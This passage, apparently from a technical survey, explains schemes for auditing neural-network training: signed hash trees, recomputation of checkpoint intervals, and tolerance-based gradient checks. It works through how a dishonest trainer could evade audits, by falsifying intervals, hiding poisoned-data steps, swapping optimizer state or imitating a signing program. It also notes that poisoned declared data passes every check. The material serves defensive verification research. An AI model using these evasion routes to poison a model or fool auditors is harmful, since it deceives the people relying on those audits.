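*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes such a scheme. The trainer builds a hash tree over the network's design, the training settings, the digests of all training examples and the initial weights. For each checkpoint, the tree also contains the step number, the weights, the list of examples used before the next checkpoint and anything else needed to continue, such as the state of the random number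 generator. With Adam, the tree would also have to include both moments. The trainer signs the root, and the auditor can repeat the entire run or a random selection of the intervals between checkpoints.

The odds of catching a trainer who falsified some intervals follow the same formula as random checks of stored blocks. If 5 of 2,500 intervals are false and the auditor checks 50 at random, the auditor misses the fraud 90% of the time. To catch it with 99% probability, the auditor would have to repeat about 60% of the run. Berghoff points out that a trainer could also claim a normal number of steps for an interval that actually contained many more, all on poisoned data. An auditor could look for intervals in which the weights changed unusually much, but the trainer could falsify the neighboring checkpoints to spread out the change. Berghoff gives no measurements of the overhead.

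The 2020 scheme also assumes that repeating the training gives exactly the same weights, but different GPUs usually give slightly different ones. AFTUNE, by Jin and colleagues, allows for small rounding differences. The provider commits to hashes of the weights and optimizer state every few steps, and to hashes of the activations and gradients between groups of layers. A block of, say, four layers and three steps is small enough to recompute inside a CPU's TEE, so the customer can have it checked without seeing the provider's weights. Jin and colleagues report that keeping these records barely slows training.

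*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead of weights. It first measures how much the gradients differ when different GPUs honestly repeat the same training, and uses that range as the limit. The provider posts its commitments on a blockchain, and a committee then repeats randomly chosen intervals. Auditing added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurements. With fixed training settings, the check wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work. It caught every attack in the tests, including skipped data and outdated updates. Keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage and transmission by a factor of 1,996.

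However, Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer state. If someone replaces Adam's second moment on the drive just before an interval begins, and the provider commits to the altered value, the committee starts from the same wrong value, so its gradients could match the provider's.

The scheme in *Training Witnesses* would be more likely to expose this, because it records every update. Each entry in a signed hash chain contains fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update, and of the data used. The state before one update must match the state after the previous one, so replacing the state between updates breaks the chain. A deliberate return to step 9,000 would break it too, unless the chain had a type of entry for authorized rollbacks. During training, a second program on the trainer's side repeats a random sample of the updates to check them. The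 auditor only has to check the finished record, which takes little computation, and can also use it to find out whether the run used a particular example. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took up to 19% more time and 11% more memory. In the practical version, an obfuscated program on the trainer's machine signs the entries, and the protection fails if the trainer learns to imitate that program.

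### Valid checkpoints from bad training

An authentic, current checkpoint may still come from a faulty computation or poisoned data, because the training program tags whatever is in its memory. If a GPU silently computes wrong gradients, the program applies them, saves the resulting weights and gives them a valid tag. Repeating training on other hardware can reveal such errors, but only in the intervals the auditor selects.

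| Problem | Do tags and a trusted counter detect it? | Does repeating a committed interval detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered or replaced a checkpoint | Yes | Often, depending on what the scheme compares |
| A GPU computed wrong results | No | Yes, if the auditor uses sound hardware and the error exceeds the tolerance |
| An extension changed gradients inside the training program | No | Yes, if the auditor uses clean software and the change exceeds the tolerance |
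| The trainer used undeclared data | No | Yes, if its effect exceeds the tolerance |
| The declared data contains poisoned examples | No | No |

Poisoned examples in the declared data pass every check because the auditor trains on them too and gets the same poisoned model. Berghoff says that verifying the training procedure does not prevent poisoning, and that someone still has to examine the data. The detection methods available in 2020 mostly looked for unusual clusters in the data or in the network's responses to it, and were not reliable against sophisticated attacks.

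Records of the data help once someone has found a poisoned example. If the run first used it at step 9,400, the checkpoint from step 9,000 is free of its influence, and the engineers can return to that checkpoint and bar the use of later ones.
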